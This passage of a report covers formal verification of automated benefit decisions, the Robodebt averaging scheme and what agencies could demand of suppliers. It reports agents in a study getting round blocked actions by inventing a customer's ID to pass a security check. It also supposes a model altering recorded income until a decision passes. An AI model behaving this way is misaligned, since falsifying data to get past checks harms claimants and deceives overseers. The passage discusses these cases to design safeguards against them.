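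A benefit decision has a fairly fixed workflow, so it should be easier to verify than the work of an open-ended agent. Semantic grounding remains difficult, because the formal rule has to mean what the law means.

The survey also describes an experiment by Sah and colleagues on simulated customer-service tasks. Their system blocked up to 94% of the agents' forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, the agents often tried another, such as inventing a customer's identification number to get past a security check. A model that drafts benefit decisions might similarly change a recorded income until the decision passes. The county can prevent this by locking the confirmed facts against edits by the model.

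These results come from one study of two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues grade the certainty of the results as very low. Blocking forbidden actions also does not have to make an agent less useful. The Agent-C system steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

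A checker that stops every wrong letter can still leave a claimant without a correct one. Federal rules normally give an agency 30 days to process an application for food assistance. An office that counts only the errors its checker blocks could overlook households still waiting for a decision.

### Robodebt

A system can apply its formula exactly, give the same result every time and still break the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did this on a large scale. It was designed to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), and it relied heavily on averaging people's incomes.

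The amount of benefit due depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. In simplified form, the scheme calculated

average income = income in the tax records / number of fortnights covered

alleged debt = Σ (benefit paid − benefit due on the average income)

where the sum runs over the fortnights in which the person received benefit.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (The real rates were different.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and has no income for the other 13 fortnights. She reports this correctly and receives 13 payments of $500. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income would have been due only $50 a fortnight, so the formula gives a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850,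 although she owes nothing. Running the formula again would produce the same false debt.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and it later reduced to zero all debts based even partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

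The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In the preface to the commission's report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

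The problem was the formula, not the arithmetic. The formula did not match the law, and an annual total is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A solver using the averaging formula as its specification would have certified the woman's debt as correct. If a lawyer had first formalised the fortnightly rule, the same solver could have searched for a person who owed nothing under the law but had a debt under the formula, and it would have found someone like her. Officials would still have had to act on the finding, and the commission heard evidence that they had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

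Averaging is sometimes lawful. San Diego County's factor of 2.167 is also a kind of averaging, and the food assistance rules provide for it.

### What an agency could demand of a supplier

A supplier who advertises "formal verification" may have proved only one of the five links. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) recommends that buyers ask where the specification came from, since a check is worth little if the model under test also decided what to check. Yin also distinguishes checking that an answer is correct from checking that it is complete, for example that it doesn't omit an exemption.

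An agency could ask the supplier for:

- the complete specification, in formal language and in words that an official can follow, with a record of which people or models wrote it
- a link from each formal rule to the legal text behind it, including exceptions and the dates when each figure applies, with the name of the lawyer who approved the translation and the results of tests on past cases
- the assumptions behind the proof, such as complete income records, the terms that an official must decide, and the compiler and hardware that the proof takes on trust
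- the certificate itself, in a file that the agency can keep, with a hash that ties it to the version of the program in use (an accuracy figure such as 99% is a test result, not a certificate)
- an independent checker that the agency can run on its own computers, written by neither the supplier nor the supplier's model
- a list of the cases not covered, including the legal provisions left out, the number of last year's cases they would have affected, and what the system does when it cannot reach an answer
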